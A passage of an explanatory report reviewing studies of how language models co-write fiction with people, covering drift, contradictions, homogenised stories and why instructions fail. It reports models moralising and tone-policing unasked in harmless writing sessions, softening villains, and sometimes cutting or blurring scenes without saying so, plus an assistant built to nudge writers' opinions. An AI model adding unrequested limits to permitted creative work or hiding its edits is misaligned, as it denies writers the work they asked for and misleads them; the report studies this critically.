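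However, models sometimes contradict early details. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used another model to find contradictions. The original fact typically appeared about a fifth of the way through the story, and for most of the types of contradiction they list, the contradiction appeared around two-fifths of the way through. The gap was longest for contradictions about places and dates. The number of contradictions grew roughly in proportion to length, which suggests that models make mistakes at a fairly steady rate and that their memory doesn't get worse as the story goes on.

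In stories by the best model, GPT-5 with reasoning, the checker found only about one contradiction in every eleven stories. It probably missed some, since it caught 55% of the errors the team planted in a test. (Two professional writers caught 17%.) When a model loses track of a detail, it may fall back on its default. For example, a locksmith whom the user made left-handed might become right-handed. *Lost in Stories* counts the contradictions but does not check whether the replacements are the model's usual choices.

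### Instructions and traits that fade

An instruction at the start of a long session can have less effect over time, even though it remains in the context. The best recent measurement comes from *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), which had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, model judges rated 18 symptoms in those messages, for a total score between 0 and 54.

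Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. The team tried three kinds of reminder. Repeating the full character description slowed the later decline by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder to stay in character slowed it by 22% to 27%. The third was a note from another model that had compared the student's recent and earlier behaviour and listed what to correct. It slowed the decline by 87%, but no method stopped it.

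The student is a character, but in a simulated chat rather than a story. Part of the fall in the score may also be natural, because a student who has already described losing her homework has less reason to mention it again. But the reminders kept the score higher in the same kind of conversation, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

The usual explanation concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences the next one. As the conversation grows, attention is spread over more text, so the opening instruction has less influence. The model's own replies could add to the problem, because a reply in which the student sounds a little less distracted becomes evidence that the student is less distracted. But this doesn't fit all the results. Each reminder was visible for only one reply, and although that reply stayed in the context, the score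 tended to fall again until the next reminder. If in-character replies were strong evidence, they should have sustained the trait for longer.

Fading traits also seem to give way to the model's usual manner, although the evidence for this in fiction is thin. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks how closely a model's internal state resembles its normal assistant role. In three open models, some writing conversations started far from that role and moved back towards it, while coding conversations stayed stable. A character might well lose some of its voice during such a shift, but the measurement doesn't cover the model's prose. Researchers who study role-play do look out for the problem, and the scoring guide in *DynSess* (2026) takes points off for a character who "gradually turns into a generic AI tone", but this doesn't show how often it happens.

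### Deleting a passage or objecting to it

If the user deletes the paragraph with the soup, it is no longer in the context when the model writes the next one. In the illustration, the probability of a bleak story goes back to 69%. If the user leaves the paragraph in and writes "too comforting", the paragraph still counts as evidence for a consoling story. The objection then has to be three times as likely in a bleak story as in a consoling one to bring the probability back to 69%. A clear objection may well be stronger evidence than that, but the neighbour and her promise remain in the context, where the model can reuse them.

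Laban and Hayashi ran a test that comes close to this comparison. At the end of some conversations, the simulated user repeated all the pieces of the request in one message. GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6. When GPT-4o got the same pieces in a fresh conversation, it scored 90.9. It had the full request in both cases, so the gap of about 14 points probably comes from the earlier exchange, including its own failed attempts.

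In a coding example from Huang and colleagues, a user asked for a program that used one method of analysing data, and later asked for a different method. With the old program in the context, the model carried over a setting that didn't suit the new method, but it wrote a correct program when the old one was left out. A model replacing a comforting scene could similarly keep the neighbour from the old scene, but there is no comparable experiment with fiction.

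An objection also has the advantage of identifying what was wrong. If the user just deletes a paragraph and asks for another, the model gets no new information, so in the illustration the replacement would still have a 40% chance of being consoling.

### When early text disappears

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a story no longer fits, the software has to drop the earliest text or replace it with a summary. If it drops the user's two bleak paragraphs from the illustration and keeps the model's consoling one, the probability of a bleak story falls from 43% to about 8%. In a real story the fall would be smaller, because later paragraphs usually keep some of the opening's mood.

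A summary preserves more, but someone has to decide what goes into it, and that is usually the model. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, tested this on fiction of up to 100,000 words. In one method, the model rewrote a summary after each chapter and saw only that summary and the outline when it wrote the next chapter. Details that seemed minor disappeared before a later chapter needed them, and some facts changed from one version of the summary to the next. In the other method, the model kept a structured record of its characters, past events and unresolved promises, and could also look up earlier chapters. A model judge then counted contradictions per 10,000 words near the end of each story:

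| Model and method | 10,000-word stories | 100,000-word stories |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, record | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, record | 6.8 | 7.2 |

These counts are much higher than those in *Lost in Stories*, but the two studies used different judges, so only comparisons within each study are meaningful. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the summary worked about as well as the record in short stories but clearly worse in long ones. Part of the record's advantage came from lookups. In a test with DeepSeek at 20,000 words, the record without lookups kept a little under half of its advantage over the summary.

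Wan and Chen measured facts, but an accurate summary can still lose the mood. "The sister left and the locksmith kept the shop" fits a bleak story and a consoling one equally well, so it gives little to steer a model away from its default if the model reads nothing else. Huang and colleagues got good results with summaries, but they summarised only the chatbot's replies and kept the user's messages whole, so their experiment doesn't show whether summaries preserve a story's mood. A summary of a jointly written story compresses both writers' text, and the model then receives the user's bleak paragraphs only in its own paraphrase.

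## Who steers when a person and a model write in turns?

In short stories that a person and a model write in turns, the person introduces more of the surprises and the model tends to build on them. The model also follows the person's mood more closely than the person follows the model's. But if the person introduces a dragon, the model still fills in details such as the dragon's temper and the villagers' reaction, so its preferences can still shape much of the story. In experiments, a model's ideas or suggestions also had some influence on the people who wrote with them.

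### Whose mood prevails

For *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing*, Fundal and Bizzoni (2026) asked 91 people in Denmark to write one story each with a model. They randomly assigned each person to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 or Qwen 2.5. The person and the model alternated for ten exchanges, writing 25 to 30 words a turn, so a finished story is about 550 words long. Both were told to continue from where the other had left off. The software could cut a turn short, so one partner sometimes had to finish the other's sentence. The team dropped four stories that were incomplete or gibberish, which left 87.

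The study measured valence by converting each turn into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculating where it lay on a line from negative words to positive ones. The models' turns averaged 0.004 and the people's −0.089. This gap of 0.093 is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.40 in each group's scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random model turn would be more positive than a random human turn about 57% of the time.

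The average also hides large differences between the models. Qwen's turns averaged 0.154, GPT-4.1's 0.085 and Llama's −0.015, while Claude's averaged −0.219, well below the human figure. Claude's turns were still about 0.3 lower than the comparison model's after the team allowed for the mood of the person's preceding turn, so although Claude's partners may have written gloomier stories, that can't be the whole explanation. The exact figures are uncertain, with 18 to 26 stories per model, but clearly not all four models were more cheerful than people.

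People and models responded to the mood of each other's writing, but the models responded more strongly. When a person's turn was one point more positive, the model's next turn was 0.232 points more positive on average. When a model's turn was one point more positive, the person's next turn was 0.091 points more positive on average. The mood of the model's writing moved in the same direction as the person's in 58.9% of turns, while the person's moved in the same direction as the model's in 49.2%.

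A follow-up study, *Humans Introduce, Models Elaborate* (Fundal, Bizzoni and colleagues, 2026), suggests that people writing with a model are less independent of it than they first appeared. It compared 97 human-model stories with 36 stories by two people and 80 by two copies of the same model. The human-model stories come from the first study's data, so the two studies can't confirm each other, but the other two groups are new. Turns averaged −0.187 in the stories by two people and 0.116 in those by two models. That gap of about 0.30 is more than three times the gap between human and model turns in the human-model stories.

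People's writing scored −0.187 for mood with another person and −0.089 with a model, while models' writing scored 0.116 with a copy of themselves and 0.004 with a person. If the two papers' scales match, as the similar spread of their scores suggests, people and models each moved about 0.1 towards the other when they wrote together. So people may adapt to a model's general mood about as much as it adapts to theirs, even though they follow it less from one turn to the next. This comparison is indirect, because different people wrote in the two settings and they were not randomly assigned.

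### Novelty and uptake

Mood is only part of a story, so both studies also measured who changes its course. They used surprisal, which is high for words that a language model finds hard to predict. A token with probability $p$ has a surprisal of $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 3 bits for one eighth. Let $S(A\mid B)$ be the average surprisal per token of passage $A$ for a model that has just read $B$. For a turn $T$, the story before it $C$ and the partner's reply $F$, the later study calculates two shares:

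$$\text{explained by the story so far}=\frac{S(T)-S(T\mid C)}{S(T)}$$

$$\text{uptake}=\frac{S(F\mid C)-S(F\mid C,T)}{S(F\mid C)}$$

A turn is novel if it is hard to predict from the story so far. Its uptake is high if it makes the reply much easier to predict than the earlier story alone does.

The paper's example is a turn that unexpectedly introduces a dragon, followed by a reply that uses it. Suppose the dragon lands outside the locksmith's shop, and the partner replies that it folded its wings and asked for a spare key. Using invented figures, the dragon turn has a surprisal of 6 bits per token on its own and 5 bits after the rest of the story, so the story reduces its surprisal by only 17%. The reply has a surprisal of 5 bits without the dragon turn and 3.5 bits with it, so the uptake is 30%. If the partner had ignored the dragon and gone back to the locksmith's sister, the uptake would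 have been close to zero.

The scoring model for the real stories was Gemma 4, which comes from a different family than the four writing models. In the human-model stories, the earlier text explained 30.2% of the surprisal of people's turns and 52.8% of the surprisal of models' turns, so people's turns were considerably more novel. Neighbouring turns also differed more in meaning when a person and a model wrote together than when two people or two models did.

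The models' turns were more predictable from their own stories, and not just because they read like machine prose, which Gemma might predict more easily. When Fundal and colleagues scored each turn after the text of another, randomly chosen story, nearly all of the benefit of context disappeared. Length and vocabulary don't explain the difference either, since the models wrote slightly longer turns and used more words that hadn't yet appeared in the story.

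The uptake figures cover all four combinations of writer and replier:

| Who wrote the turn | Who replied | Surprisal of the reply without the turn (bits per token) | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Model | 3.39 | 30.0% |
| Model | Person | 4.70 | 12.0% |
| Person | Person | 4.78 | 17.2% |
| Model | Model | 3.33 | 38.4% |

### Does the person lead?

Fundal and colleagues conclude that people introduce the material that lasts and models elaborate on it. In the first two rows, a person's turn has two and a half times the uptake of a model's, but this doesn't settle the matter because uptake depends heavily on who replies. It is 30.0% or 38.4% when a model replies and only 12.0% or 17.2% when a person does, whoever wrote the turn before.

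Averaged over both kinds of replier, uptake is 23.6% for turns by people and 25.2% for turns by models, so there is no sign that people's turns are more influential in themselves. Models even make slightly more use of another model's turn than of a person's. The person leads in a mixed pair mainly because the model follows so closely, and perhaps also because people give a model less attention than they give each other. The participants knew that their partner was a model, and some may not have taken its contributions seriously.

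The reason may not matter much to someone writing with a model, because the next passage still depends more on their turn than on the model's, but it does help predict what would happen under other conditions. Both partners were told to continue from where the other had left off, and a chatbot is likely to take that literally. A model told to surprise its partner might have led more often. All four models also date from 2024 or 2025.

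Both papers also claim that surprising turns have more influence than predictable ones, but this result is largely built into their measure. They score influence by "resonance", the sum of a turn's novelty and its uptake, both in bits, and find that resonance rises with novelty. Even if novelty had no effect on uptake, resonance would rise by one bit for each extra bit of novelty. The actual slopes were 0.94 for people's turns in the first study and 1.07 for pairs of people in the second, so novelty made little difference to uptake.

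The slope was steeper, 1.22, for the mixed stories in the second study. But that figure pools people and models, and people's turns scored higher on both novelty and uptake. That difference alone would raise the slope above 1, even if each writer's surprising turns had no more uptake than their predictable ones.

Uptake also covers only the next turn. A model might give the locksmith a brother in the second exchange, and the person might write about something else in the third but bring the brother back in the eighth. The brother has then shaped the story, but he adds little to the measured uptake. Ten short exchanges leave little time for such returns anyway.

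### Following the story and filling its gaps

Two of the printed examples show that predictable turns can still change a story. In one, a whale hears music, and the person writes that the whale changes and climbs onto land. The model adds that her body feels lighter and more fluid, as if the music had rewritten the rules of what she could be. This continuation scores as highly predictable, but it makes the change a liberation, when the person hadn't written whether it was painful or frightening.

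In the other example, a character in a fairy tale tells some suspicious birds that she is looking for her Lord and Saviour Jesus Christ, which the narration calls a fib. The model has one of the birds reply that if she wants a friend, they could help her find the owl again. This too counts as following, because the owl was already in the story. But the reply also ends an odd comic detour and returns the plot to its earlier goal, which would seem like steering if a human partner did it.

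The heroine of another printed example is named Elara, one of the overused names that Hamilton and Mimno counted. The example starts at the fourth exchange, so it doesn't show who named her, but it was more likely the model than the user.

These examples suggest how a model can follow a person's text closely and still have the strong defaults that StoryScope and similar comparisons find in whole stories. The model may continue what the text has established and use its defaults for whatever the text leaves open. In the Aarhus experiments, the person could add or correct something about every 30 words, which left fairly little open at any one time. A user who sends a prompt and gets back a complete story leaves far more open.

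This reconciliation is an inference, because neither Aarhus study counted narrative features such as tidy endings or stated themes, but it fits how a model uses the story so far as evidence of what should come next. If it is right, a model's defaults should become more visible as its turns get longer. An experiment could test that by giving the model 30, 100 or 300 words a turn while keeping the person's turns at a fixed length.

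*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides some related evidence from a different kind of collaboration. Each story passed through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. Either a person or a model carried out each stage. The work of 333 participants produced 427 texts, successive versions of about 150 stories. People more often removed or transformed what they received, while models tended to keep it and elaborate.

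When a person wrote only the plan and models did everything else, the stories became more varied and remained so through all the later stages. Independent readers rated them about as creative as stories by models alone. A person who wrote the draft from a model's plan added much less variety. At least in this setting, models preserved a person's large choices, and the plan was an effective place to make them.

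### What a model's ideas do to people's stories

The Aarhus participants wrote half of each story, but many people use a model only for ideas and write the text themselves. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested this by having 293 people in Britain each write an eight-sentence story for young readers about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group worked alone, the second could request a three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and the third could request up to five. The writers couldn't copy the ideas into their stories or ask the model to change them.

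A separate group of 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to the model. Access to five ideas from the model raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings by 9.0%, where usefulness meant that a story suited its readers and could become a publishable book. Writers who scored lowest on a word-association test of inherent creativity gained the most, while those who scored highest gained almost nothing.

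The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group was 0.87 points higher when writers had access to one GPT-4 idea and 0.72 points higher when they had access to five. Both increases are about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among unaided stories. Stories by writers with access to the model were about 5% closer to a GPT-4 idea than unaided stories. Offering five ideas hardly weakened this effect, perhaps because many writers asked for only one or two.

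The result shows that a model's preferences can influence stories even when the model wrote none of the final text. It doesn't show which preferences these were, because a similarity score doesn't identify what the stories shared, such as a plot twist, a kind of hero or a tone. The experiment also didn't let writers converse with the model.

Several 2026 studies reach broadly the same conclusion under other conditions, though none is an exact replication. Li and colleagues found higher creativity ratings and less variety when models handled every stage than when people did. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that results become more alike as more people use the same AI agent, and that finer-grained interaction and more varied agents help preserve diversity.

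*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) is the closest test of ordinary chatbot use. In it, 200 people each wrote a story of 250 to 350 words, half of them with free access to GPT-5 mini. Everyone first had up to five minutes to plan without the model. Of those with access, 91% asked it for at least one complete draft. The drafts were very similar, and many opened with the narrator waking up somewhere.

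People then changed the drafts a great deal. Their final wording was about as varied as that of people who wrote alone, but their stories were still more alike on most measures that combine meaning and style, even though the writers had a chance to plan their own plots first. Jo and Raghavan take this to mean that deeper structure and style stayed more uniform, which is plausible, although these measures can't separate structure from style.

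Writers who kept little of the model's text produced stories about as varied as unaided ones. But they chose how much to keep, so they may have been more independent writers to begin with. A bonus for originality seemed to make the assisted stories more varied, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The difference was significant in a second experiment, in which 400 people wrote product pitches.

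### Opinions and cultural detail

Two experiments outside fiction show more directly how a model's bias can influence a writer. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, while the others saw suggestions from GPT-3, configured to argue either for or against social media.

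People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for its side. They wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, so they weren't simply accepting whatever it suggested. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Few people noticed the slant, and even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

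The slant was deliberately strong, so a model's ordinary habits in fiction probably don't have an effect of the same size. Nobody has tested whether people who write with a model come to prefer its kind of ending.

How the team built the assistant also suggests that models follow what a writer has settled. At first, GPT-3 dropped its assigned opinion when the writer argued strongly for the other side, so the team had to insert a hidden reminder just before the writer's latest sentence. Even with the reminder, the assistant supported its assigned side in 86% of the full sentences it suggested, but in only 62% of the sentences the writer had already begun.

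Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, studied a slant that nobody had deliberately added to the model. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and to write an email asking for leave. Some participants saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. The average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. A program identified the writer's country correctly 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them.

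The suggestions seemed to move Indian writers towards American style more than they moved American writers towards Indian style, but both effects were small. The significance tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although only 118 people wrote them, so the results are less certain than the reported p-values imply.

The first food GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Most Indian writers ignored these suggestions. Christmas was the subject of 3 of 24 Indian festival essays written without the model and 5 of 36 written with it, about the same share. The descriptions changed more than the choice of festival. One person who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with their family. Another, who also chose Diwali but had suggestions, wrote of family gatherings, gifts and a time "filled with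 happiness and warmth", and much of this generic description came from the model.

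## Why do instructions sometimes fail to change these choices?

A user who dislikes a model's choice can ask for something else, and this usually works for concrete details. Gupta and colleagues note that even GPT-3.5 included almost every detail the user had listed for the Meredith Lexington story. The user hadn't mentioned the narration, and the model used an omniscient narrator who reports what the characters think and feel.

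Some requests have less effect than the user hoped, for four main reasons: the instruction didn't specify the choice, the model followed it on the surface but not in the structure of the story, training or earlier text outweighed it, or a developer's content rule applied. Any of these could explain a disappointing scene, such as a quarrel that ends in a hug.

### The instruction leaves the matter open

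Suppose a user asks for a sad ending to a story about a locksmith and her estranged sister. In the model's version, the sister falls ill, the two forgive each other at the hospital, and the sister dies. The user objects that the sisters were never supposed to make up. But the request only asked for a sad ending, so the model followed it and defaulted to forgiveness where the request left the choice open. If the sisters stay apart once the user asks for that, the original instruction wasn't specific enough.

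The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots that finish a book* relays a *New York Times* report on authors who write romances with AI. One of them, Sonia Rompoti, a psychologist in Athens, wanted curvy heroines, but the AI kept caricaturing their bodies. In one passage, a chair groaned when the heroine sat down. Rompoti's request specified the heroine's size, but perhaps not how the narrator should treat it. The article doesn't quote her prompts, so she may also have asked explicitly for respect and the AI ignored it. One writer's account doesn't show how often this happens.

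### The model complies only on the surface

Now the user asks for an open ending, in which the reader never learns whether the sister comes home. The model's last sentence is "Whether she would ever come back, nobody could say," but in the paragraph before it, the locksmith has forgiven her sister, sold the shop and found peace. One way to detect this mismatch is to delete the sentences that announce the requested feature and check whether the story still has it, which this one doesn't, because it ends tidily without its last line.

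Villains are the best-studied case. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, gave models scenes from novels, each with a character profile, and told them to perform the character as an expert actor would. The test had 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. A model acting as judge then listed every inconsistency with the profile and gave it 1 to 5 points for severity. The score for a character is

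$$S=5-0.5D-0.1D_m+0.15T$$

where $D$ is the total of these points, $D_m$ is the largest single deduction, and $T$ is the number of times the character speaks. A character who speaks six times and has one lapse worth 4 points scores 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 3.5. These are the averages over all models:

| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons, who are virtuous and selfless | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good characters | 3.14 |
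| Egoists, who put their own interests first | 2.71 |
| Villains, who set out to do harm | 2.62 |

Scores fall most, by 0.43, between flawed but good characters and egoists. Villains score only 0.09 below egoists, so selfishness seems to cause most of the difficulty, with malice adding little. The fall is consistent across models but modest, at less than one extra point of deductions per character if the characters speak equally often. Rarity in fiction probably doesn't explain it, because egoists were more common than paragons in the collection from which the team drew its test.

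Among villainous traits, models did worst at portraying hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness. Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models to be honest and helpful. Their figures only partly support this, because "loyal" had the highest average penalty of the ten most common traits at every moral level, and loyalty hardly conflicts with safety training. Yi and colleagues also point out that Claude Opus 4.1 ranked near the top for general chat but 16th of 18 for villains. Such rankings can't isolate the effect of safety training, because the models differ in many other ways.

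A scene from a fantasy novel shows surface compliance. Two ancient schemers, Maeve and Erawan, meet outside Erawan's tower, and each wants to outwit the other. Claude Opus 4.1 turned the scene into a shouting match with insults and physical threats, so its characters are recognizably villains but no longer scheme. GLM-4.6, the model with the best villain score, wrote calculated smiles and small provocations. Models had far less trouble with Francis Begbie from *Trainspotting*, who is violent and impulsive, perhaps because open aggression is easier to write than deceit.

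A later study, *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026), supports this reading. It tested five open models on 211 characters, about half of them immoral. Every model scored lower on the immoral characters, both in interviews and in scenes with several characters. As the number of immoral characters in a scene rose, the models still conveyed personality traits such as extraversion fairly well, but did much worse on motives, especially goals and moral values.

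Jun and colleagues also compared two stages of one OLMo model's post-training. The gap between moral and immoral characters was 4.53 points after training on example answers and 7.63 points after learning from comparisons. Between these stages, the score for fidelity to an immoral character's profile fell from 13.44 to 7.01, while the score for moral characters rose slightly. This is good evidence that learning from comparisons made the problem worse in this model, but it doesn't show that safety was the reason, since raters may prefer pleasant characters for other reasons.

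Both studies used models as judges, although Jun and colleagues confirmed their overall trend with human raters. Neither had human writers play the same roles, so some of the difficulty may come from the characters themselves. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Romance writers describe a similar problem with sexual tension. Coral Hart, who produced more than 200 AI-assisted novels in a year, says that chatbots asked for a love scene will write one but usually jump straight to its climax, skipping the slow build-up her readers want. Content rules probably don't fully explain this, because Hart found that even programs willing to write explicit scenes made them "rushed and mechanical". Those programs may not have been able to write a slow build-up at all.

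### Training or context outweighs the instruction

A user starts a session with the instruction "Nobody in this story ever apologises." The model follows it for several scenes, but in the tenth, the locksmith's brother says, "I'm sorry, I should have called." To narrow down the cause, the user can give the same instruction in several new conversations and ask for only that scene. If the apology doesn't appear, the earlier text was probably responsible. If it keeps appearing, the cause is more likely to be training, or an inability to write the scene without an apology.

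Li, Qu and Chang (2026), in *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, give some evidence that earlier text keeps influencing a model after it is told to change course. They held 24 writing sessions with Gemini 3 Flash, and at some point in each they told the model to stop and do something completely different. In 10 of the sessions, at least two of three raters judged that the model stayed too close to what had come before. This happened in five of the six sessions on folktales, a genre with strong conventions of its own, so training may have added to the effect. The raters were the paper's three authors, and they often disagreed.

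*Co-Writing a Novel With an Agent*, a blog post by a novelist, describes spending days on a style guide with a model's help. The model agreed with every point, but in the next scene it wrote what the novelist calls therapy-speak, with characters who diagnose their own emotions and say things like "You're safe." This habit apparently comes from training. A model's agreement with a rule shows only that agreement is a likely reply, not that the model will follow the rule.

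### Why "do not write X" can fail

A user normally has to name something to ban it, and having it in the context may make the model more likely to write it. A ban also leaves open what should replace the banned thing. Suppose a model ends 50% of its stories about two sisters with a hug, 30% with a letter of forgiveness and 20% with a silent parting. The user bans the hug, and the model obeys perfectly. If the other two endings keep their relative odds, 60% of the stories now end with the letter and 40% with the parting. The share ending in forgiveness, whether by hug or letter, has fallen only from 80% to 60%.

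Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how often a model breaks a ban. Each of 2,500 questions had one natural one-word answer, and the prompt forbade that word. For example, the model had to name the capital of France without using "Paris". Let $P_0$ be the probability that the model gives the word when nothing forbids it. The chance of a violation was roughly

$$P(\text{violation})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,2.95-2.76P_0}}$$

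This gives about 6% for a word with a $P_0$ of 0.1 and about 39% for one with a $P_0$ of 0.9. In the actual counts, the model broke the ban in 5% of answers when $P_0$ was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was 0.8 or higher. Bans therefore work worst on strong defaults, which users are most likely to want to ban.

Naming the banned word explains only some of the failures. In 27% of them, the ban raised the word's probability, compared with 13% of the cases where the ban worked. In another 40%, the ban clearly lowered the probability but not by enough, and in the rest it changed little. Rana tested one small model, and many of the questions had no good alternative answer. A story nearly always allows other names and endings, so banning one may work better in fiction than in Rana's tests.

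In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models the instruction "do not mention X" followed by filler text. In most of them, X became more likely, especially after text on a related topic. The effect was minimal or reversed in GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newer models. These results are weak evidence about current chatbots because several of the models are old base models not trained to follow instructions. The team also measured only the probability of the word, not whether it appeared in a finished text.

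The closest experiment in fiction comes from *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* Models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 took turns writing stories from the same prompt. Each saw all the earlier machine stories for that prompt and had to write one as different from them as possible. Stories by the same model became somewhat less alike, but machine stories still resembled one another far more than they resembled human ones. The instruction didn't specify how the stories should differ, and seeing the earlier stories could have made the new ones more like them. The experiment can't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of seeing those stories, because it had no condition in which models saw them without being told to differ.

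The novelist with the style guide reached a similar view from practice. Positive rules, such as having a character speak in short sentences, worked while the model was drafting. Bans on hedging or therapy-speak worked better as a separate revision step. The novelist thinks a model has difficulty writing and checking for forbidden patterns at the same time, which is plausible but untested. A finished draft also contains the exact sentences to change, which could make a ban easier to follow.

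### A content rule applies

In another story, the locksmith's apprentice blows open a vault, and the user asks for the exact recipe for the explosive. The model writes the scene without naming any ingredients and adds a note that it can't provide working instructions. A content rule is the obvious explanation, because the note states the limit and only the recipe is left out. That rule wouldn't explain a softened argument elsewhere in the same story.

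Models don't always disclose that they are following a content rule, so a cut or a vague passage can look like a stylistic choice. Open refusals are easier to count. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) studied 275,635 story prompts from WildChat and found that the models refused about 23% of explicit prompts (those with sexual, fetish or body-humour content) but only 1.9% of the others. The models were older versions of ChatGPT, and the count misses scenes that a model softened without comment. Still, a content rule is unlikely to be the reason a model fails to follow an instruction about an ordinary family quarrel.

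In their 24 sessions with Gemini 3 Flash, Li, Qu and Chang looked for what they call "dark patterns", behaviours that can suppress or distort a writer's creative process. They combined four forms (folktale, poem, children's book and novel) with six topics, three sensitive, such as a serial killer, and three harmless, such as making breakfast. In each session, they sent a fixed message to provoke each pattern. To provoke moralising, they asked for the hero to realise that lying was the only way to save the day. To provoke tone policing, meaning attempts to soften or restrain the emotional tone, they asked for dialogue in slang.

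By majority vote of the raters, the model moralised in six of the 24 sessions and policed tone in five. It moralised in five of the 12 sessions with harmless topics but only one of the 12 with sensitive topics. A content rule should have the opposite effect, since developers have more reason to restrict stories about serial killers than stories about breakfast. The pattern suggests a preference, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

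The prompts are poorly suited to separating a preference from a rule. None of the provoking messages contained a request that a developer would be likely to forbid, so there is no clear case of a rule to compare with the rest. A request for a hero who learns something about lying also invites a moral, and folktales and children's books often have one, so a model that comments on honesty may be following the genre. No message included the instruction "no moral", so the 25% measures how often the model moralised unasked, not how often it ignored an instruction. A better test would add that instruction to half of the sessions on each topic.

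### When several causes fit

These failures often have more than one cause. Training may explain why a model writes a shouting villain, while surface compliance describes how the result looks. The share of the gap closed measures how far an instruction worked, but it doesn't explain why the rest of the gap remains. A single reply can't establish the cause either.

Defining failure beforehand makes it easier to tell whether a model has ignored an instruction. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a method for testing whether models keep to an assigned role, includes a scenario in which a lich-king, Lord Malachar, must stay threatening and reject all offers of friendship. If someone says the safeword "lantern", the model should pause or calm the scene. The model has failed if Malachar softens before the safeword, but has followed its instructions if he softens afterwards. Without this written exception, a reader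 who saw only the softened villain could not tell whether the model had failed.

### What moves easily and what does not

Names, places, objects and single events seem to be the easiest things to change, and they are also what users mostly try to change. Deshmukh and colleagues found that about 40% of the edits between successive versions of a story prompt concerned the plot. Prompts with more distinctive vocabulary tended to produce stories with more distinctive vocabulary, although the correlation was weak (0.19, or 0.35 for the first 100 words of each). After a long series of edits, the final story also seemed more likely to differ in overall shape from the first, but the method for classifying shapes is unreliable.

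In 600 series with at least three revisions in a row, the last story was only slightly more distinctive than the first. The prompts hadn't become more distinctive either, so this isn't evidence that the model failed to follow them. For example, a user who asks for Canadian neighbours instead of Korean ones may get them and still have a very typical story.

Features that depend on the whole story, such as a villain's hidden goals, slowly building tension, and how much one draft differs from the next, seem harder to change. In *Style over Story*, an instruction to be unconventional changed which settings and events models picked but not how often they picked style. Editing the prose of Gemini's stories barely affected StoryScope's ability to recognize them. One possible reason is that a model can add a scarf in one sentence but must leave a sister's motives out of every sentence to keep them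 hidden. The comparison is rough because these studies used different models, instructions and measures. None of them gave one model equally explicit requests for single-sentence details and whole-story features and counted how often each succeeded.

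## What can a writer do during the session?

A writer can influence the story before, during and after the model's drafting. Experiments have tested some techniques for this, but others are supported only by writers who use them or by a plausible argument.

| When | Technique | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before drafting | Settle the main plot choices | Tested in experiments |
| Before drafting | Say what should happen, not what shouldn't | Practitioners' reports (experiments show only that bans often fail) |
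| While drafting | Ask for several options with probabilities | Tested in experiments |
| While drafting | Raise the temperature | Tested in experiments, with little effect on the story |
| While drafting | Supply sample prose | Practitioners' reports |
| While drafting | Work in short passages | Untested |
| While drafting | Replace unwanted text instead of arguing | Practitioners' reports (experiments only outside fiction) |
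| After drafting | Check structure before wording | Untested |

Suppose a writer wants a scene about two estranged sisters and sends an open prompt: "Write a scene in which a locksmith's sister walks into the shop after ten years away." Given the defaults that StoryScope and similar comparisons found, a model might well produce something like this invented passage:

> The bell over the door chimed. Elara looked up, and her chest tightened. "I should have called," her sister said. For ten years Elara had rehearsed her anger, and now she couldn't find it. "You're here now," she said. Some locks, she realised, only open from the inside.

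In the model's draft, the sisters make up within five lines, emotion is described as a feeling in the chest, and the narrator states the theme. The writer had wanted the sisters to part as strangers, but she didn't mention that in her prompt.

### Settling the choices before the first draft

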